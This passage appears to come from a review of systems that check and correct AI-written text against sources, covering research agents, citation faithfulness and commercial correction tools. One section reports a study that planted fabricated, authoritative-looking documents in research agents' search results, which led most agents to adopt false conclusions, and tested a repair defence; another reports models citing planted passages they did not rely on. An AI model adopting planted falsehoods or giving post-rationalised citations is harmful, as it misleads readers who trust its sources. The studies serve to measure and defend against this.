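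Another option is to set a minimum for one measure and compare editors on the other. Someone correcting a signed article might accept only revisions that keep at least 80% of the text, then choose the editor with the best attribution. This is easier to explain than a weighted mean, and RARR already limits edit distance in the same way. The disadvantage is the sharp cut-off. With a minimum preservation score of 80, RARR would pass on factual answers and reasoning chains but fail on dialogue replies, where it scored 78.1.

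A minimum preservation score is easier to defend on text without errors. Kai and colleagues count edits per 100 characters in Chinese professional writing. Their annotators made 0.33 edits per 100 characters in paragraphs with only a factual error. DeepSeek-V3.2, using one of the retrieval methods they tested, made 1.15 in paragraphs with no errors. It made considerably fewer when it worked as an agent. An editor that falls below the minimum on error-free text should not run unsupervised on good drafts, whatever its combined score.

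The third option is to report how attribution and preservation change together as the settings change. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) did this in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* with 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Each answer came with its source document, so the system didn't need to search. The system split the answers into claims, and three versions of it handled the unsupported ones differently. The first deleted them, the second replaced them with text from the source where it could, and the third tried to rewrite them first. The second and third versions deleted any claims they could not repair.

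For example, one answer claimed that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

The table shows how much of the text each version kept and how many answers two language models still judged to contain unsupported content.

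| | Text kept | Unsupported content (Qwen) | Unsupported content (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Every step that keeps more text also leaves more unsupported content. If we use the share of answers that Qwen judged clean as a proxy for attribution, deletion has a higher harmonic mean of attribution and preservation than rewriting (53.4 against 48.5). With β = 2, rewriting scores higher (63.6 against 59.4). Mulakkayala and colleagues decline to name a winner and argue that researchers should report such systems as "operating points" until there is evidence of what readers prefer.

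The checker's threshold also trades support against preservation. The system sends a claim for repair if its estimated probability of support is below the threshold. At 0.10, it flagged 1,098 claims that human annotators had not marked as unsupported and missed 254 that they had. At 0.90, it flagged 2,217 and missed 108. The higher threshold therefore caught 146 more unsupported claims but also flagged 1,119 more of the others. At 0.50, the threshold the researchers used, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had marked as clean.

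The trade-off curve is unreliable if either support or preservation is measured badly. The judges ranked the three methods in the same order, but their estimates of how much each one helped differed by up to a factor of nine. Of the answers that people had marked as clean, Qwen marked 26% as clean and a third judge, Gemma, only 2%. The share of text kept is easier to count but can be just as misleading. For example, when the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's classy ambiance with a source sentence about its overwhelming menu, the new sentence counted as retained text.

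## Correcting long research reports

A research agent is an AI system that searches the web over many steps, keeps notes and writes a long report with citations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. Four wrote reports averaging about 4,500 tokens, or very roughly 3,400 words, and the fifth wrote about twice as much. First drafts from the agents that cite sources averaged between 62 and 153 claims, depending on the agent.

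A long report makes many more claims than a paragraph, so checking it takes far more searches. The larger problem is that its sentences depend on each other, often across paragraphs. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example about solar cells. The first sentence reports laboratory efficiencies above 45% and cites a source. The second attributes "this dramatic increase" to layers of different semiconductors, and the next paragraph concludes that solar farms will need less land. Neither later claim has its own citation.

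If an editor opens the source and finds a much lower efficiency, correcting only the number would leave both later claims unsupported. In a full report, the number may also appear in the summary, a table and the recommendations, several pages from the only citation.

### How often reports go beyond their sources

Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, had four commercial agents write investment reports on 25 large American companies, following the formats of two professional research firms. Language models then extracted about 19 to 30 claims per report and compared each with the page it cited. The table shows the share of claims missing from the cited page, then the share that nobody could check because the link was too general, changed over time or didn't open.

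| Agent | Firm A format | Firm B format |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% / 2.9% | 10.8% / 6.1% |
| Gemini | 17.3% / 13.1% | 11.7% / 43.3% |
| Perplexity | 18.5% / 5.9% | 17.2% / 1.7% |
| Grok | 34.1% / 12.7% | 45.7% / 13.7% |

For three of the four agents, 10% to 20% of claims were missing from the cited sources. Grok did much worse. Gemini's 11.7% is misleadingly low because the checker could not assess nearly half of its claims in that format. About 21% of the claims the checker could assess were missing from the source. Some of the missing claims may be true but cited to the wrong page.

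Chen and colleagues found somewhat higher rates on general research questions. In first drafts, the cited pages supported 63% to 83% of the claims that cited them, depending on the agent and question set. Many claims had no citation. For example, reports by OpenAI's agent made 64 claims on average, of which 29 had a citation, and the citation supported 21 of those.

These agents date from 2025. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones still vary widely, scoring nine systems from 0 to 100 on the quality of their evidence. ChatGPT's research agent, running on GPT-6, scored 86, Claude's scored 70 and Qwen's scored 40. These scores are not error rates, and they are rough because the automatic evaluator agreed with human preferences about evidence on only 59% of the report pairs that people compared.

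### Tracing a claim back to an earlier citation

Checking only cited sentences would skip more than half of the claims in OpenAI's reports. DEER, a benchmark for research reports, recovers some of these claims by identifying the earlier sentences they depend on.

DEER first has a language model sort the report's claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation. Type B claims rely on a source cited earlier in the same paragraph, and type C claims rely on one cited in a previous paragraph. Types D to F cover statements about the report's structure, the report's own reasoning, and claims with no source that the model can recover. DEER checks only types A to C against outside evidence.

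For each sentence sᵢ, the model then lists the earlier sentences R(sᵢ) that it depends on. If C(s) is the set of citations attached to a sentence, the sources to check for sᵢ are

V(sᵢ) = C(sᵢ) ∪ C(sₖ) for every sentence sₖ in R(sᵢ)

The sentence about solar farms has no citation, so C(sᵢ) is empty. It depends on the sentence about efficiency, so it inherits that sentence's source. A separate step then checks whether the source supports the claim about land.

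This second step limits the harm from a wrong link. If the model links a claim to an unrelated citation, the source won't support it, and DEER won't count the claim as supported. The step doesn't help when the model misses a link, which can make a well-sourced claim look unsupported. Even a correct link may not be enough, because a claim can be a sound inference from a page that doesn't state it. For example, a page on laboratory efficiency might not mention land at all.

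Each step also makes some errors. With the settings Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use, GPT-5-mini found 91% of the claims experts had identified. It separated checkable claims from the others with an F1 score of 0.79, and the final check against sources scored 0.87.

DEER uses the links only to score reports, but an editor that had corrected the efficiency figure could use them to find and recheck every sentence that depends on that figure. The editor would also need to run new searches for evidence on the claims that DEER leaves out. In the solar example, these include an unsourced statement that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, which is probably the sentence most in need of checking.

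### When the sources are misleading

Tracing a claim to its source doesn't help if the source is false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how research agents handle false sources and whether a repair agent can correct the resulting reports.

Zhu and colleagues took 100 research tasks and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent a specific false conclusion for each. One task asks how chemists should model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion is that a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian has a keyword that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3%, and has been adopted by 92% of research groups in the field. They checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative sources to confirm that each was false.

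DeepSeek then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, styled them as papers, news articles, blogs or social-media posts, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low standing. Five models with web search examined every document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five classified as misleading. After a further check by hand, 5,933 remained. The researchers inserted these into the agents' search results and published nothing on the web.

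The tests covered two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it.

No report reached the false conclusion without the planted documents, but 54.7% did when one was available. Adding more documents made little difference; the rate peaked at 61.0% with three and fell to 58.3% with five. The table shows how the rate varied with other conditions, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model.

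| Condition | Share of reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Style: paper, blog, news, post | 61.0%, 53.0%, 44.0%, 37.5% |
| Institution's standing: high, medium, low | 61.0%, 57.7%, 46.2% |
| First appearance: start, middle, just before writing | 40.5%, 44.2%, 85.5% |
| Place in search results: top, spread out, bottom | 66.2%, 65.5%, 64.5% |

The documents' effect depended most on when they appeared. If they appeared early, later searches could find other evidence that displaced them. If they appeared just before the agent wrote the report, it usually accepted them. Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate was only 8% for documents from low-standing institutions.

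The models could recognise these documents as misleading. Five models had rejected every document when checking each one individually, including all three that ran the agents. Those three accepted the same material during a longer research task, which suggests that a separate check afterwards might catch it.

Zhu and colleagues' repair agent makes such a check. It runs on the same model that wrote the report, and first lists the claims that matter to the report's conclusion. It then searches again for evidence on each one. The agent keeps a claim if the evidence supports it, corrects it if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise qualifies or removes it. It keeps the report's original structure.

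The second search used the same collection as the first, including the misleading documents. Before repair, 60% to 76% of DeerFlow's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 58% afterwards. With Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models on a general ability index, the rate fell from 76% to 58%, a reduction of about a quarter. The lowest rate after repair, 20%, came from a model that had started at 60% or 65%, a reduction of roughly two-thirds.

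Zhu and colleagues also tried warning the agent at the start to treat what it retrieved as unverified until reliable sources confirmed it. With the warning alone, rates were 37% to 57%. Combining the warning with repair gave the best results for two of the models, and the lowest rate was 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination gave a rate of 62%, slightly worse than the warning (57%) or repair (58%) alone. The researchers suspect that the repair agent found the misleading documents again and accepted them, although a difference of four or five reports in 100 could also be due to chance.

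The test was harsh because the documents were relevant, well written and all in agreement. But a report could still pass without giving the right answer, as long as it no longer endorsed the false conclusion. The adoption rate also doesn't show how many true claims the repair agent weakened or deleted.

### What agents damage when they revise

Chen and colleagues measured the losses that the adoption rate leaves out. They used 266 research questions, each with a checklist of what a good report should cover. After an agent wrote its first report, a language model playing the user asked it either to cover a checklist item it had missed, to change only the format (for example, by adding a glossary), or simply to reflect on the report and revise it.

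The table shows how often the agents fully met the content requests and how much of the earlier material each kind of revision damaged. Damage is the share of items at least partly covered in the first report that the revision covered less well.

| Agent | Content requests met | Damage: content request | Damage: format request | Damage: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
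| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents damaged 16% to 28% of what they had already covered, averaged over the three kinds of request. For every agent except DR Tulu, fulfilling a content request lowered total coverage on all three sets of questions. For example, if a report covers nine of 13 items, a revision that adds one and damages three will usually reduce its coverage.

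In one case, the user asked for more variety in sentence length in an article about the software company Palantir. The revision had shorter sentences and a comparison with Sherlock Holmes, but dropped a paragraph on how the company's early revenue came mainly from government contracts. In another, the user wanted more on the creative abilities and specialised training of the AI model DeepSeek R1. The revision listed 20 references, down from 34, and dropped the in-text citations.

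Citations often got worse in this way. After content requests, the share of cited claims that were supported fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent. Perplexity's agent did worst when told only to reflect, and 68% of those revisions had no citations.

Over four versions of a report, the agents kept meeting about 90% of the latest requests but undid earlier ones. By the fourth version, Perplexity's reports satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to that point. When several requests came in one message, the agents met most of them and did less damage. This suggests that an editor should collect its corrections and make them together.

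Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on 75 of the questions. One turned the user's request into a step-by-step editing plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. For OpenAI's agent, damage after content requests fell from 29.6% to 16.1% with the plan and 10.7% with the separate model. But the share of cited claims with support fell by 26 points with the plan and 30 with the separate model, compared with 22 without either remedy.

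These agents ran on models that are now old, and most of the content requests asked for missing material rather than corrections of false claims. In a trial on only ten questions, OpenAI's stronger o3 agent still showed 19% damage after content requests. Correcting a fact might disturb less text than adding a topic, but even format requests affected the content, which they should have left unchanged.

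### Repairing only the claims at fault

The planned edits still passed through a model that regenerated the whole report. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead restricted the model to a few local replacements. It addressed research proposals that claimed to introduce a method already established in an earlier paper. The method may still be good, so the correction should credit the earlier paper and keep the research plan.

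Giving the model the earlier paper when it writes a proposal does not ensure that it credits the paper properly. In 175 proposals written with the paper available, the model recognised the paper's relevance in 137 but gave it proper credit in only 61. In 71 proposals, some of them also counted above, the model claimed that another part of the design was new, but the same paper already covered 37 of those parts.

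RINI (Research Idea Novelty Inspection) first finds statements in a proposal that claim an earlier paper's method as the proposal's own. It links each statement to an exact passage in the earlier paper that establishes the method, then checks whatever the proposal still presents as new against the same paper. After these checks, a model suggests up to four edits, each specifying the exact words to replace. A program rejects edits that are too large or don't match the original text. If the edits fail, the original stays unchanged.

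Du and colleagues compared RINI with two simpler methods on 360 proposals. In self-revision, the model received no added evidence. In direct revision, the model received the same paper as RINI and the same statement that the paper had established the method, then revised the whole proposal. Five annotators judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. The first two columns of figures cover the 240 proposals that needed correction, and the last two cover all 360.

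| Method | Successful repair | Correct credit | Outputs with new errors | Technical method preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | 11.7% | 12.0% | 16 | 359 |
| Direct revision | 39.1% | 53.2% | 29 | 344 |
| RINI | 72.2% | 75.3% | 0 | 358 |

A successful repair had to correct the false claim of novelty, add no new error about what the proposal contributed, and keep the useful content. RINI beat direct revision by 33 points, with a margin of error of about eight points.

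Both methods had the same evidence, so the difference came from how they used it. Direct revision gave correct credit in 53.2% of cases but succeeded in only 39.1%. At least 14% of its revisions credited the paper correctly but still failed, for example by claiming something else as new or by damaging the plan. The gap for RINI was only 3 points. This smaller gap is consistent with the purpose of RINI's second check and small edits, but Du and colleagues tested the whole procedure at once, so it is unclear how much each part contributed.

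One proposal presented a search method as new. The method compares each word of a query with the words of a passage and adds up the best matches, as an earlier system, ColBERT, already did. RINI made four replacements, including one that credited ColBERT and one that turned claims of better performance into questions to test in the experiment. It kept the method, comparison systems and evaluation plan.

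RINI's lead was smaller when reviewers saw only the final text of one proposal per topic. They agreed that 24 of 30 RINI versions needed no further correction, compared with 19 of 30 from direct revision. RINI's task was also easier than editing a long report. The researchers supplied the decisive paper and specified which claim to examine, so RINI didn't have to search. A false premise running through a 20-page report could easily need more than four edits.

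### Recognising a worse revision

People judged RINI's repairs, while Wu and colleagues tested whether an automatic evaluator could tell when a revision had made a long report better or worse. They took one report on each of 40 questions and made a better, a worse and an equivalent revision of it. Human reviewers confirmed that each revision had the intended effect, and the evaluator scored the revisions against the originals.

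The evaluator correctly identified 32 of the 40 improvements, 26 of the 39 equivalent revisions, and only 19 of the 40 revisions that made a report worse. These results may be optimistic because Wu and colleagues set the threshold for a tie on the same examples. RACE, an older scoring method, identified 20 of the harmful revisions, the most of the four methods they compared. An editor that discarded a revision only when the new evaluator's score fell would have kept 21 of the 40 harmful ones.

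## Editing afterwards compared with citing while writing

Most systems search for sources before writing, and the model cites them as it writes. Some research agents also check each finding before using it in the next step. Research-and-revise editing starts with a finished draft, then retrieves evidence and corrects the draft against it. A simpler kind of system adds citations to the draft without changing the text.

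Only editing can repair an existing text. If the text has not been written yet, either method is possible, and most researchers have chosen to search for evidence first. Letting the model fetch more evidence partway through writing is still rare, and Schreieder and colleagues found it in only 4% of the approaches that draw on outside sources.

### Citations added during or after writing

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing with adding citations to a finished draft. Nearly all the tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The datasets include ALCE (open questions with short source documents), LongBench-Cite (open questions with long source documents), REASONS (citations in scientific papers) and FEVER (short factual claims).

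The comparison covers a plain version of each approach, with one round of retrieval, and a more elaborate one. The elaborate system for citing while writing, CoT Citation, reasons step by step about the evidence. Its counterpart for citing afterwards, CEG, retrieves evidence repeatedly, then attaches and verifies citations.

Each cell shows citation correctness, coverage and seconds per item. Correctness is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of given citations that are right) and recall (the share of reference citations found).

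| Dataset | Plain, during | Plain, after | Elaborate, during | Elaborate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.32 / 0.34 / 6.5 | 0.34 / 0.62 / 9.1 | 0.21 / 0.37 / 17.2 | 0.42 / 0.75 / 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.17 / 0.58 / 5.5 | 0.09 / 0.78 / 5.8 | 0.12 / 0.65 / 17.5 | 0.12 / 0.78 / 9.7 |
| REASONS | 0.28 / 0.80 / 4.1 | 0.27 / 0.81 / 10.1 | 0.27 / 0.97 / 9.6 | 0.26 / 0.99 / 6.6 |
| FEVER | 0.77 / 0.70 / 3.0 | 0.67 / 0.75 / 2.8 | 0.94 / 0.27 / 3.4 | 0.77 / 0.74 / 2.4 |

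Citing afterwards had higher coverage in all eight comparisons but lower correctness in six, though several of those differences are tiny. It was faster in the elaborate versions and slower in the plain ones, except on FEVER. Saxena and colleagues recommend it for most high-stakes work and would reserve citing while writing for strict checks of individual claims.

Two oddities make that recommendation hard to rely on. First, Saxena and colleagues define coverage in almost the same words as recall, yet CoT Citation has a recall of 0.88 on FEVER and a coverage of 0.27. It is therefore unclear what coverage measures, and coverage is the metric on which citing afterwards does best. Second, a version that added citations without any retrieval scored 0.88 for correctness on ALCE, with perfect precision. That is more than twice the score of any system with retrieval on the same data, and it contradicts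 the paper's conclusion that retrieval improves citations everywhere.

Two annotators from a university library also judged 100 outputs for each method on each dataset. The evidence backed every claim in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Citations that were invented or came from outside the collection appeared in 37% and 41% of outputs, respectively.

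None of this tests editing. Saxena and colleagues list RARR among the methods that work on finished text, but they did not run it, and their own systems added sources to drafts without correcting them. A mistake does more harm in editing than in citing, because a wrong citation leaves the sentence unchanged, while an editing system that relies on the wrong page may rewrite a true sentence to match it.

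### Sources the model did not use

A common objection to sources found afterwards is that they only rationalise an answer the model already had. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if its source supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the source must also have been among the documents the model retrieved and have had a causal effect on the statement.

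Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a page that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful because the model didn't take the answer from the page, even though the citation would look the same if it had. By this definition, a citation that a system adds to a finished answer is "unfaithful to the model by design".

Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where sources are complicated and readers may struggle to judge whether a source supports an answer. These readers may trust a citation as a record of how the model reached its answer.

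They suspected that models also do this when they search first. To test that, they took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for this kind of work, added them to other documents, and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when they had picked it at random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before.

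Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions from five retrieved passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer into a passage that the sentence did not cite, left the supporting passage in place, and ran the model again.

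In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, which otherwise mentions neither Ledger nor the film.

The model cited the passage containing the planted words for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which all use Wikipedia passages. The rate was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers. Without the planted words, the prompt is identical to the original, so the model gives its original answer. That answer never cites the passage for that sentence, so the planted words account for the whole effect.

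The control matters more when the altered passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model had cited every such passage before Khan and Bhuyan added anything. Afterwards, they counted any citation of the passage and got rates of 79% to 90%. Those rates would look alarming without the control, which shows that the planting lowered the rate from 100%.

These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, probably in part because the citation formats differed. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. The Qwen model could cite only one, so citing the altered document meant leaving out the original.

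Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded correct final answers, whether or not the agent cited the right passage. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was three points worse on RAGTruth.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the results. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words, which could make the new citation reasonable. They did not check by hand how often this was the case.

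### What the reader is checking

In ordinary use nobody plants phrases, but real pages often share wording with an answer by coincidence. A reader who opens the cited page and looks for the answer's words will find them and may stop checking. Khan and Bhuyan regard this as worse than an ordinary error because it defeats the check a careful reader would make.

A defender of editing can reply that the attribution report is meant to list sources that support the text, wherever the text came from. If an article confirms that Ledger played the Joker, a reader can rely on it even if the model learned the fact in training. By this standard, the plot summary is a bad citation because it doesn't support the sentence, and how the citation came about hardly matters.

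This reply is stronger for editing than for only adding citations. One of Wallat and colleagues' tests of faithfulness changes the relevant fact in the source, after which the model should either change its statement or rely on something else. RARR's correction to the passage about noses would pass, because if the article had given three hours, the editor should have written "3 hours". Even a sentence that RARR checked and left alone depends somewhat on its source, since a contradicting snippet would have triggered an edit. A system that only attaches citations could skip that snippet and look for a page that supports the sentence.

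The reply fails for sentences that RARR kept because its search found nothing useful, since RARR never checked them against evidence. It also does not remove the bias towards pages that agree with the draft, which neutral search questions only reduce.

Searching first does not prevent post-rationalisation either, since the models in both experiments had the passages before they started writing. A citation produced during writing looks like a record of where a sentence came from, so an unfaithful one may mislead readers more than a source that a system openly added later.

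### Checking findings before they are reused

Editing afterwards works poorly when an early mistake sends the rest of the research in the wrong direction. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. An agent that wrongly settled on Ronald Reagan as president could find his wife's real birth date, calculate her age correctly and still give the wrong answer. An editor that later changed Reagan to Jimmy Carter would also have to repeat the search and the calculation.

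PANINI-DR, a research system, tries to catch such mistakes as they happen. It splits a question into smaller ones and records which answers depend on which. A research agent proposes an answer to each small question, with evidence. A separate verifier accepts the answer only if the evidence supports it and rules out plausible alternatives. It would reject Reagan as an answer because he was not in office on the date of signing. After a rejection, the research agent gets the reason and can try again, up to five times by default.

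Turali and colleagues measured the value of this by removing the verifier and the checks on cited evidence. The table shows the results with the same underlying model, gpt-oss-120b. Scores are accuracy, except on MoNaCo, where many answers are lists and the score is F1.

| Benchmark | Score without checking | Score with checking | Median prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (150 questions) | 57.3% | 73.3% | 453,000 → 1,042,000 |
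| FRAMES (200) | 69.5% | 79.5% | 35,000 → 125,000 |
| MoNaCo (200) | 0.517 | 0.583 | 47,000 → 288,000 |

Checking raised accuracy by 16 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where the model must identify something obscure from detailed clues, and by 10 points on FRAMES. With checking, the model also had to read 2.3 to 6 times as many tokens. The verifier uses only about 3% of the prompt tokens on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of the increase comes from the research agent, which keeps searching after a rejection.

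The test therefore combines the effects of checking and of more research. The extra research often produced new values or different sources. Of 101 answers the verifier accepted after an earlier rejection, 40 had a new value and 37 paired an old value with different sources. More retries did not always help, and accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 66.0% with a limit of ten.

An answer can be wrong even when the findings behind it have been checked. On 17 BrowseComp-Plus questions, PANINI-DR retrieved every document that annotators had marked as relevant but still got the answer wrong. Given only the marked documents, the same model answered 14 of the 17 correctly.

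These benchmarks score short answers, so they don't show whether checking during research produces a better long report than editing one afterwards. Computing time is also hard to compare, but a small editor such as PURR needs only seconds per passage once it has the evidence. The two methods could work together, because a model can misstate a checked finding when it writes the report, and an editor could correct the error.

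### Products from Google and Microsoft

Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that checked answers but did not edit them. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, an older help page, describes a button under each answer that ran a Google search on the answer's statements and then highlighted them. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents the feature as an example of good design and describes the progress messages users saw during the check, such as "Evaluating Gemini's statements".

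A green highlight meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found either content likely to be different or nothing relevant. Statements without a highlight either made no factual claim or gave the system too little information to judge. Google warned that a green link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response", so a link could support a statement without being its source.

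Using orange for two meanings was unfortunate, because users had to click on each statement to find out whether Google had found conflicting content or nothing.

The newer version of the page, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes a Sources button that opens a panel of links related to parts of the answer. Some answers have no links. The page no longer describes double-checking.

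A developer sends Microsoft's service a text and the sources it should agree with, and the service detects statements that the sources don't support and returns a corrected version. It does not search the web, so it covers only the revising half of research-and-revise editing, and Microsoft has optimised it only for English. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) announced a preview of the feature on a Microsoft blog in September 2024, and Microsoft's current documentation, *Groundedness detection*, still labels it a preview.

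One of the documentation's examples shows why someone should check the corrected text. A customer asks for the current interest rate, the draft answer is 5%, and the source text is "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The figure now matches the source, but the date is missing, so the customer may mistake an old rate for the current one.

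In another example, the patient is Kevin in a medical summary but Jane in the source, so the service changes Kevin to Jane. That is right if the summary contains a slip, but if someone attached the wrong patient's record, the change would erase the only visible sign of the mistake. Microsoft advises developers to make sure their sources are accurate, particularly in healthcare, but the service cannot check this for them.

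### What a reviewer can accept or reject

A Gemini user could open the pages behind a highlight but had no edit to accept or reject. Microsoft's service returns the corrected text as a whole. In a slower mode meant mainly for development, it can also give its reason for flagging a passage. The documentation describes no step in which a person approves a change, and it lists less manual review as a benefit. A developer who wants an approval step has to build one, for instance by displaying the differences between the original and corrected text.

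To judge a factual edit, a reviewer needs the old wording, the new wording and the snippet that prompted the change. RARR has all three while it runs, but its attribution report doesn't link snippets to edits. RINI's word-for-word replacements would be easy to review one at a time, but edits that depend on each other would need to be grouped.

The reviewer also needs to see the text that the system did not change. A screen that shows only proposed edits would hide the errors the checker missed, and the reviewer might assume that the rest of the text was sound. Missed errors were the larger problem in Masimov and colleagues' cardiology test.

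Judging the quality of the output does not show whether such a display helps people find errors. Saxena and colleagues had two annotators judge the systems' answers and citations, but did not test whether readers catch more mistakes with one kind of citation than with the other. Wallat and colleagues call for research into how attribution affects users' trust. A direct test would mix wrong edits with right ones, then count how many of each the reviewers accept and how long they take. Asking reviewers which version they prefer would not be enough, because people can prefer a text that has drifted from the original.
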